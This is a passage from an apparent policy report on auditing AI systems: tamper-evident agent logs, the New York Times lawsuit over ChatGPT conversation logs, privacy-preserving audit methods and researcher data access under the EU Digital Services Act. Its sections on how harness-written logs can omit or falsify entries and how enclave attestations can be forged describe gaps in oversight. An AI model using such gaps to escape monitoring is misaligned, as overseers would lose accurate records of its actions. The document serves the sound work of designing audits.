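A company that keeps a hash chain in its own files can rebuild the whole chain, so the chain gives little protection against tampering by the company itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the chain with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. *Audit Trails* offers outside timestamping as an option, but it should be compulsory for a log meant to convince outsiders.

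Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built the outside copy into their system. For every action, the recorder notes what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed, along with the documents and software versions involved. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model vendors may forbid customers to log it. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree and publishes a root that also covers the earlier batches. The root goes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The researchers measured what each layer added, using simulated agent activity:

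| Design | Median time per event (millionths of a second) | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Rival versions of the log detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured log with hash chain | 48 | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| The same, with Merkle trees | 49 | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with published roots | 48 | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

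The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry, which no later fingerprint covers. The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers tested only attacks that the design should catch by construction. At the fees they assumed, publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger batches cost less but leave a larger number of recent events unprotected until the next root is published. With batches of 100 events and one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history.

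*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action against a policy before it runs and then writes a signed, hash-chained record. That is far slower than the flight recorder but negligible beside the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. The paper also notes that *Audit Trails* covers the life of a model, from training to monitoring, but not the individual actions of an agent. A company that deploys agents would need both kinds of record. Neither seems to add much overhead, so overhead is a weak reason to keep a log that anyone can edit without being detected.

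### Intact logs can be false or incomplete

All these methods detect changes made after an entry was written, but they can't show that the entry was true or that the log contains every event.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the point about missing events. Suppose a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. In one case, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, and every signature and hash is valid. The firm's claim is true only in the first case, so no test that reads this log alone can confirm it.

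Confirming the claim requires a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every email must pass through. But a single email with no matching entry in a complete list of approvals is enough to refute the claim.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied the problem in agent harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually write the log as well. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the harness wrote the log. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

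Logs also had gaps when nobody had interfered with them. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, failed to log tool calls that the model had made, because it discarded replies it couldn't process and recorded neither the replies nor the fact that it had rejected them.

Comparing a log with a second record exposed alterations much more reliably than reading the log carefully. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs. The AI reader that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. Dai and colleagues then kept a separate log, outside the harness, of all messages to and from the model and all the programs that ran. On new runs, with the rules for comparison fixed in advance, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations. In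 84 unaltered logs, the comparison reported only tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

The model's vendor can provide another record to compare with the log. Its stored copies of all 708 model calls in that test matched the separate log exactly. This kind of copy was also needed in the Lisbon hotel case. The tasks in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes, so nobody yet knows how well the comparison works for agents that run for days.

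Certificate Transparency avoids the problem of missing entries because browsers refuse unlogged certificates. The equivalent for agents would be a rule that other companies' systems refuse any request that arrives without a receipt from a log. The hotel in Lisbon, for example, would reject a booking from an unlogged agent. Such a rule seems hard to bring about because millions of businesses would have to turn away paying customers, whereas a few browser makers could impose their rule on the whole web. And when an agent deletes a file on its own company's servers, no outside party is involved. A gateway inside the company would have to refuse unlogged requests, and outsiders would need some assurance that agents can't bypass it.

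A receipt also would not make the entry correct. The travel company's log could have faithfully recorded "05/06" and the customer would still have had no room.

### Public proofs for private logs

Certificates are public documents, so publishing a list of them exposes little. AI logs hold customers' messages, personal data and trade secrets, so strangers can't be allowed to browse them for suspicious entries, as they did with the certificate logs when they caught Fina.

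The proofs do work for AI logs. A company could publish only the roots, which reveal nothing readable about the entries, and outsiders could check that everyone sees the same roots. An auditor who later obtained a transcript could check it against the published root, which would reveal any alteration since publication. Altered transcripts were also a concern in the Hugging Face incident.

The auditor does not need to see the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a company can disclose three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. *aiAuthZ* lets a company erase old personal data but keep the fingerprints, so the chain still passes its check. This would help a European company that must both delete personal data and keep an audit trail. Software could also analyse the logs privately and release only totals.

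These arrangements still depend on the company's cooperation. A published root proves that a record existed, but the company can still refuse to hand the record over, and if it loses the data or the keys, nobody can recover the contents. The hotel guest in Lisbon would also have to learn that the log existed and get permission to see her part of it before she could say that the date was wrong.

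## ChatGPT conversation logs: oversight against privacy

Published fingerprints can prove that nobody has altered a chat log, but an auditor still has to learn what the log contains, and most of it is other people's private conversation. A copyright suit in New York shows how hard it is to arrange such access. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers and authors brought similar suits. The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users. The evidence was in OpenAI's output logs, which hold users' prompts and the model's replies.

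Unlike an outside researcher, a court can compel disclosure. But the publishers still faced an auditor's usual problem, because the company they were investigating held the main record of what its system had done.

### An order to keep deleted chats

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers complained to the court that evidence was being lost. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not said it would. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might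 require it.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most businesses that connect their software to the model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exemptions: ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, and API customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI therefore kept chats that people with free accounts had deleted, but still removed large companies' deleted Enterprise chats on schedule.

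OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, a study of only the remaining chats will underestimate infringement, because the deleted chats contained more of it.

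OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It kept a limited set of chats from April to September 2025, which it said only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The order had come almost seventeen months after the Times sued, too late to preserve anything OpenAI had deleted in the meantime.

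### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions The New York Times. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, the conversations were drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024.

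In October 2025 the publishers and OpenAI disagreed about who would read the sample. The publishers wanted all of it, while OpenAI proposed to search it and hand over only the relevant chats. OpenAI would search using agreed terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article. For everything else, classifiers (programs that label each conversation, for example by topic) would produce statistics without revealing any text.

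OpenAI pointed out that the publishers and their expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations related to their works. That would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million chats. The others belonged to people who had no part in the suit and no chance to object, and who had asked ChatGPT about their finances or immigration status. In 2010, a federal appeals court had blocked a wholesale handover of wiretapped calls for similar reasons. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, since Wang had declined to make the Times hand over its own chats with OpenAI's models.

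The publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She reasoned that chats unrelated to journalism were also relevant, because OpenAI's defence rests partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. She relied on three safeguards for users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the parties may do with the evidence.

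Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people the government had wiretapped, because users give their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company keeps them in the normal course of business. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), a later motion by the publishers, he also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

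OpenAI's plan would have exposed far fewer people. N-gram matching is good at finding word-for-word copying, but it misses paraphrases. OpenAI would also have run the searches that might prove the case against it, and the publishers would have had little means of checking that it had run them properly.

### What de-identification leaves in

De-identification software looks for details that directly identify a person, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. This is fairly easy in a spreadsheet with all the names in one column, but in a chat they can appear anywhere. A few ordinary facts may also identify someone in combination. Suppose a user writes, "I'm the only midwife on the island, and my ex-husband, who runs the ferry, wants custody." The message contains no name or number, but people on the island would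 know who wrote it.

In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users with a number in place of each name. The number linked each person's searches, and two reporters identified one of the users from what she had looked up. In its brief, OpenAI noted that the reporters worked for The New York Times. It added that its own tool was not designed to remove private material that doesn't directly identify anybody, such as medical details or confidential source code.

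Removing too much can also make logs hard to use. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. It had added layers to an AI redaction tool, and Wang said the result was "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. News Plaintiffs complained that even in this version the tool had blacked out some of the publishers' own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches.

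No setting of the tool would have satisfied everyone, because the name of a local newspaper is evidence in this case but also suggests where a user lives. User numbers like AOL's pose the same problem. They help outsiders identify a user, but without them an auditor can't see that one person made the same dangerous request in ten separate chats.

### Records that came to light late

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described as "recently discovered". The conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They could therefore show what the model did without the filter.

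They appear to be the two sets, of 78 million and 10 million, that the publishers describe in their July 2026 motion. According to the publishers, OpenAI had assembled and de-identified the larger set for internal tests by June 2023, and had tools for searching such data. In May 2025, however, an OpenAI engineer told the court that the company's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. OpenAI says the 78 million chats had been available since April 2025 on a machine it had set up for the publishers to inspect training data.

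The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and replaced about 10% of the agreed sample, partly because the originals no longer existed. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the company had deleted billions of logs. In August OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The public version of the motion blacks out much of the engineer's testimony, so outsiders can't judge how far it supports the publishers' accusation.

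OpenAI was still using the sample in October. Its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting in early November for a ruling on whether training on their articles was lawful.

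Whoever is right about the accusations, the two sides spent months designing a sample without a shared list of the available data. An auditor should ask for such a list first, including copies made for research and any search tools the company has already built. OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable form for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them, so an auditor who could run a search every month would avoid much of the work of decompressing them.

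### Contracts under which nothing is kept

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not log their prompts or the replies. A court order to preserve logs therefore cannot preserve these exchanges, and the EU AI Act's minimum retention period would rarely do so either.

Auditors then have no vendor copy of what the model received and returned, the kind of record that could have shown where the ambiguous date in the Lisbon booking came from. They must rely on whatever the customer chose to save. The vendor also cannot search past conversations for a fault that affected many customers, as OpenAI might want to do after a bad update.

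Businesses have good reasons to want these contracts. A hospital may be unable to use a model if another company stores its patients' details, and nobody can steal or subpoena text that was never stored. The May 2025 order gave businesses another reason.

As a compromise, the customer could keep the text while the vendor keeps only a fingerprint of each prompt and reply. In a dispute, an auditor could check the customer's copy against the fingerprints. The vendor should mix a random value into each fingerprint, or somebody could identify a short reply by guessing it and comparing fingerprints. The fingerprints would be little help if the customer had deleted its copy.

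### What a random sample can miss

Twenty million conversations sounds like plenty, and for common behaviour it is. But suppose that a billion conversations include 20 in which a model gave somebody serious help with a weapon. A random sample of 20 million takes 2% of the total, so each case has a 98% chance of being left out. The chance of missing all 20 is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Two times out of three, the auditor would find nothing. Larger samples do better, but they expose many more people:

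| Sample from a billion | Chance of missing all 20 cases |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 67% |
| 50 million | 36% |
| 100 million | 12% |
| 140 million | 5% |

OpenAI's logs contain tens of billions of conversations. If the same 20 cases were among 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would miss them all 98% of the time. To find rare events, an auditor has to search the whole log, or at least use a classifier to pick out suspicious chats and sample those more heavily. With a classifier, the audit is likely to miss cases that the classifier doesn't flag.

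Sampling suits the publishers' question better. Finding 24 reproductions in 20 million chats implies a rate of about 1.2 per million, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.8. Even this very low rate would mean about 12,000 reproductions in ten billion conversations.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error, not the effect of chats missing from the pool. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise logs. If people who copy articles tend to delete those chats, the true rate is higher than the estimate, and drawing more chats from the same pool won't correct it.

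### Automated summaries

An auditor can also study logs without receiving them. Suppose a health regulator wants to know how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice about medicine doses. An AI model could read the conversations and report only general patterns to the regulator.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described an early system of this kind in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

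1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, under instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. The system drops any group that comes from too few users.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that reveal private information.

The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, so a reviewer reading them one by one would probably have missed the network.

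Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on which work tasks people give to Claude. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) ran classifiers on about a million de-identified messages, and OpenAI says no member of the research team could read them. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen, Ghazi and colleagues, adds a mathematical guarantee that limits what conversation summaries can reveal about any one user. Clio has no such guarantee because it relies on a model to follow instructions.

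The health regulator might learn from a system like Clio that questions about painkillers are common and that many come from parents. She could discover a problem she hadn't thought to ask about, which is the main advantage over a fixed search. But if only a handful of answers were dangerous, step 3 would probably remove them, or the grouping would hide them among thousands of harmless ones. She would also have to trust the company to run the system on all the relevant chats and to publish every group, including the embarrassing ones.

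### Remote queries

The regulator could write her own question as a program and have it run on the company's machines, instead of reading the company's summary. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops software for this purpose. In its procedure, the company gives the outsider fake records with the same structure as the real ones. The outsider writes and tests a program on the fake records, then submits it. The company checks that the program won't reveal private data, runs it on the real records and returns the result.

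Beers and Toner (2025) describe two pilots in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. In one, outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithms of the platforms Dailymotion and LinkedIn. The other concerned the evaluation of advanced models and involved the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body. The pilots suggest that companies will accept the arrangement for some purposes. However, neither involved searching a chatbot's conversation logs, where free text makes it harder to write a useful program without seeing examples. The method could also suit requests for platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

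With remote queries, the regulator could count replies that recommended more than a safe dose of a particular drug. She would never see the chats, so she might not notice that her program had mistakenly counted a line from a crime novel. The company would know exactly what she was investigating and could refuse a query on privacy grounds. She would have to trust the company to run her program unchanged on the complete log.

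In a related arrangement, OpenAI let The Times and its fellow publishers (the News Plaintiffs) inspect its training data on computers it provided in a secure room in San Francisco. The publishers describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* replies that the publishers had asked for the change that caused the loss, that it affected only a temporary drive, and that they could have run the searches again. In both accounts, the publishers lost work on a machine that OpenAI controlled. Outsiders who work this way need the right to keep copies of their own programs and results.

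### Sealed hardware

Special hardware can reduce the need to trust the company to run the right program. Some processors can create a sealed area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, where data stay encrypted in memory to prevent even the computer's owner from reading or changing them. The processor also computes a fingerprint of the program inside and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation.

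The regulator and the company would first agree on a program and record its fingerprint. The company would then load the program into the enclave, and the regulator would check that the attestation showed the same fingerprint. If the fingerprints matched, the program would decrypt the logs inside the enclave, count the unsafe replies and release only the total. The program could also check the logs against a previously published root.

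Sealed hardware hides only what the agreed program keeps out of its output, so a program that prints whole chats still exposes them. The regulator can't use the attestation to check whether the company supplied all its logs. The regulator also has to trust the chip's design and manufacturer, but Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that this trust has limits. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, which would let an attacker forge attestations.

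The attack requires physical access to the server. Enclaves mostly protect a customer's data from a cloud provider or a remote hacker, and many buyers accept that they don't protect against physical attacks. But an AI company under audit may own the data centre, and so have physical access to the server. For a high-stakes audit, the enclave would be safer in a data centre run by somebody else, though the company would then have to send its encrypted logs there.

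### Differential privacy

Even a total can reveal something about one person. If the regulator learns that 20 users received unsafe advice, and that the total is 19 without one particular user, she knows that this user received it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the result.

A method satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if adding or removing any one user's data changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so someone who sees the result can learn only a little about whether a given person was in the data.

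For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and centred on zero. Its scale b depends on the largest number of records that one user may contribute, k:

b = k / ε

The probability that the error exceeds t is e^(−t/b). Setting this to 5% gives t = b × ln 20, or about 3b. If each user adds at most one record, k = 1 and b = 2, so the published count is within about 6 of the true count 95% of the time. If each user can add up to 100 records, b = 200 and the margin is about 600.

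In the first case, a true count of 20 would usually appear as between 14 and 26, which is accurate enough to show that unsafe advice occurs. In the second case, the noise would obscure the count. A count of a million would be accurate enough for almost any purpose in both cases.

The company could cap each user at one record, which keeps the noise small but discards most of heavy users' activity. Someone who extracted dangerous instructions in 100 separate chats would count once. This works for estimating how many people a problem affects, but an investigator couldn't use the results to find the worst offender, because differential privacy is meant to hide what any one user did.

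Repeated questions weaken the protection, because the regulator could average many answers to the same question, each with fresh noise, and recover the true count. The ε values of separate queries therefore add up, and the company sets a limit on the total, known as a privacy budget. If ten questions share a budget of 0.5 equally, each gets 0.05, and the margin for a one-record count rises from ±6 to ±60. Somebody has to decide how to divide the budget among the regulator, researchers and the company.

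The regulator must also trust whoever adds the noise. A company that wanted to hide a problem could report a low number and blame the noise, unless the noise came from an agreed program running in sealed hardware. Adding noise this way would give her a trustworthy count of whatever the log contained without showing her any conversations. She would still need to read some of the chats to find out why the model recommended the wrong dose, and a court or another authority would have to decide which ones the company must disclose.

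## The EU Digital Services Act: a legal right to platform data

The publishers suing OpenAI got its chat logs through a court order. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, gives regulators and researchers a right to companies' data without a lawsuit. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission has put about 25 services in this group, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Pornhub and Google Search.

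Each company must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates in the EU every year, and take steps to reduce them. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' mental health. Because the company writes the assessment itself, the DSA gives outsiders two ways to check it. Article 40 provides access to the company's data, and Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. Before the DSA, researchers depended on whatever access the platforms volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

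### Three routes to the data

Regulators have the widest access. The Commission or a national regulator can demand the data it needs to check that a company complies with the DSA, much as authorities can demand logs under the AI Act. Regulators can also make the company explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. This helps because they can rarely tell from a table of recommended videos why the system chose them.

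Article 40(12) gives researchers access to data that are already public, such as posts or product listings. A study of an election may need millions of posts, too many to collect by hand, and platforms can block the software that collects them. Researchers apply directly to the platform, and they may be academics or work at non-profit organisations.

Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, such as which posts each user saw or how the platform's moderation software works. Only "vetted researchers" can obtain these data, and only for a specific project that a regulator has approved. Each member state has such a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the project. For most of the platforms, that coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

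### A request about Google's AI summaries

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. News publishers fear that people will read the summary and not visit the sites it draws on. At the end of October 2025, in the week the rules on vetted access took effect, the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch requested data on how many people still click through to a website after a search. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out how such requests are handled.

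Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the platform's. AlgorithmWatch expected to work with the German regulators first, but Google's EU base is in Ireland, so the final decision belongs to Coimisiún na Meán. The applicants have to show that they:

- belong to a research organisation and have no commercial interest in the project;
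- have disclosed who is paying for it;
- need these particular data, for the period requested, to study a systemic risk in the EU or a measure against one;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- will publish the results free of charge.

Researchers who request personal data must also name a legal basis for using it and show that they have assessed the risks to the people concerned.

The coordinator then either sends the platform a "reasoned request" or tells the researchers why it won't. The request states when access must begin and end and how the platform must provide it. The coordinator publishes a summary of the request on the portal. Google could ask for changes only if it did not have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It would have to propose an alternative.

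If Google rejected the coordinator's decision, it could ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and the mediator can't impose a result. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point.

| Step | Time limit | Weeks since the application |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator sends the request to the platform | 80 working days | 16 |
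| Platform asks for changes | 15 days | 18 |
| Coordinator answers | 15 days | 20 |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 21 |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 33 |

A platform that used every step could therefore delay access until nearly eight months after the application. The coordinator is allowed more than half of that time and may also extend its 80 days if it gives reasons.

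How the data are delivered depends on how sensitive they are. Google could send total numbers of clicks as an ordinary file. The coordinator could insist on a secure processing environment for individual users' search histories. This is a closed computer system, run by the platform or another company, where researchers analyse the data but can't take them away. The delegated act would prevent some of the trouble that publishers had when they inspected OpenAI's training data in a secure room and lost some of their work. The operator must provide enough computing power, and the platform may not restrict standard analysis tools or impose its own deletion rules unless the reasoned request allows it. The platform must also supply codebooks, which explain what each field in the data means.

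The best evidence on AI Overviews may be in Google's own experiments. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to some users and withholds it from others. If Google tested the summaries this way, comparing the two groups would show how many clicks other websites lost because of the summaries. The delegated act lists A/B test results among the data that researchers may request.

### The first year

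By mid-September 2026, the coordinators had not approved any requests for non-public data, according to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Bruns (2026) summarises her conference talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. But less than two weeks earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access. AlgorithmWatch's announcement mentions only an application, so Vermeulen and Lemoine may have mistaken the request for its approval.

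The 80 working days for an application made in that first week expired around the end of February 2026. Weller said that coordinators question applicants over several rounds before considering approval, which may explain much of the delay. If she is right that no application had succeeded, nobody could have completed a study with data from this route by then, and platforms' willingness to obey a reasoned request had not been tested.

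Access to public data has a longer but mixed history. Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger (2024) found that application forms were often unclear and hard to find on platforms' websites. Platforms still disagree about which data are public, and their procedures differ greatly. Researchers tracking applications have found that X rejected about three-quarters of those it received, while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

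The Commission has enforced this part of Article 40. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to public data. In December it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for three breaches. One was obstructing researchers, by forbidding them in its terms to collect public data with their own software and by creating needless barriers in its application process. The other two concerned X's verification badges and its archive of advertisements, so the total is a poor guide to the penalty for obstructing researchers alone.

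### What platforms object to

The Commission invited comments on a draft of the delegated act before adopting it. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) analysed ten submissions made on behalf of 15 of the 25 services then designated. The DSA never defines "data", and the companies proposed narrow readings. Amazon and Booking.com wanted the word to mean only raw numerical datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data at all.

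Platforms also argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. The platforms were inconsistent, but the risk is real, as the AOL search logs showed. The vetting and secure environments address it better, because they let a coordinator match the protection to the sensitivity of the data. Under the delegated act, a coordinator that receives a security objection must weigh how likely and serious the harm is, and whether the chosen method of access already prevents it.

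Trade secrets get similar treatment. According to the delegated act's introductory notes, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify a different form of access with stricter confidentiality.

Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data, for example by writing software to record something they don't currently record. The delegated act largely accepts this, because a platform may object that the data do not exist if it substantiates the claim. Researchers can therefore study only what the company has chosen to keep. The AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to keep some logs but doesn't give researchers access to them. The delegated act does require one set of logs, the records of researchers' access that the operator of the secure environment must keep.

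### What researchers complain about

Researchers who have never seen a platform's internal records have to guess what data to request. To help them, the delegated act requires each platform to publish a catalogue of its data, including data about the risks it has identified. The first catalogues appeared in November 2025, and Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial. Annabell found large differences between them. Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and tools, while the fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on content moderation.

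Platforms are allowed to leave data out of their catalogues, but researchers can still request it. This mainly helps those who already know what large platforms tend to record. Weller recommended the work of Jeff Allen at the Integrity Institute, who has mapped the kinds of data platforms hold internally. GESIS was preparing to monitor the catalogues, which might embarrass the companies that list the least data.

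Another complaint is that researchers can get access only to study systemic risks. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*, a commentary from an Argentine centre for free-expression research, argues that this rules out other worthwhile studies. The list of risks is broad enough to cover most research on elections, discrimination or children. But the project must concern the EU, and a researcher who only wants to understand how a recommender system works has to connect the question to one of those risks.

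Applicants must also apply separately for each platform, which makes comparing platforms more work. Weller warned that they can't request data available elsewhere, but the delegated act lets them do so if they justify it, for example by showing that the public version is unreliable. This exception matters to anyone who needs to check a platform's published figures against its internal records.

### Yearly audits

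Article 37 makes each company pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor judges whether the company meets its duties under the DSA, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and must answer the auditor's questions, so the auditor has more access than any researcher. The fee may not depend on the audit's result, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

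The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the auditor recommends changes where the company falls short. Within a month the company must say how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. It then publishes the audit and its response. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulators receive the full text. This is sensible because the company can't use redactions to hide a finding from the people who could fine it.

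*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the latest risk assessments and audits. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that the checks would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. This is some evidence that an auditor will fail a client that pays it. It also shows that a company can fail twice without changing its policy. The audit itself carries no penalty, and only the Commission can fine a company of this size for breaching its duties on systemic risk, by up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

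Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. To estimate how many the company missed, a researcher would need to examine a random sample of unlabelled videos for signs of AI.

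The companies' descriptions of risk can be selective too. The Commission was investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere and posted on X. An auditor who only checked whether X had considered AI-generated images would miss the more important question of where the images were made.

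### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission used the one for search engines.

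It is unclear whether the decision covers the answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions, but that other designations have covered only part of a service. Snapchat's, for instance, covered its social network but not its private messaging. They suggest that even if the designation excludes ordinary chat, it might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. If that argument fails, much of what people do with ChatGPT could fall outside the required assessment.

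AI search was partly covered already, because Google Search is on the Commission's list. Google filed a risk assessment for AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*. In April 2026, after newspaper publishers complained, the Italian coordinator asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and a related product, AI Mode, according to Reuters' *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). The Commission can demand Google's click data to examine them without waiting for AlgorithmWatch's application.

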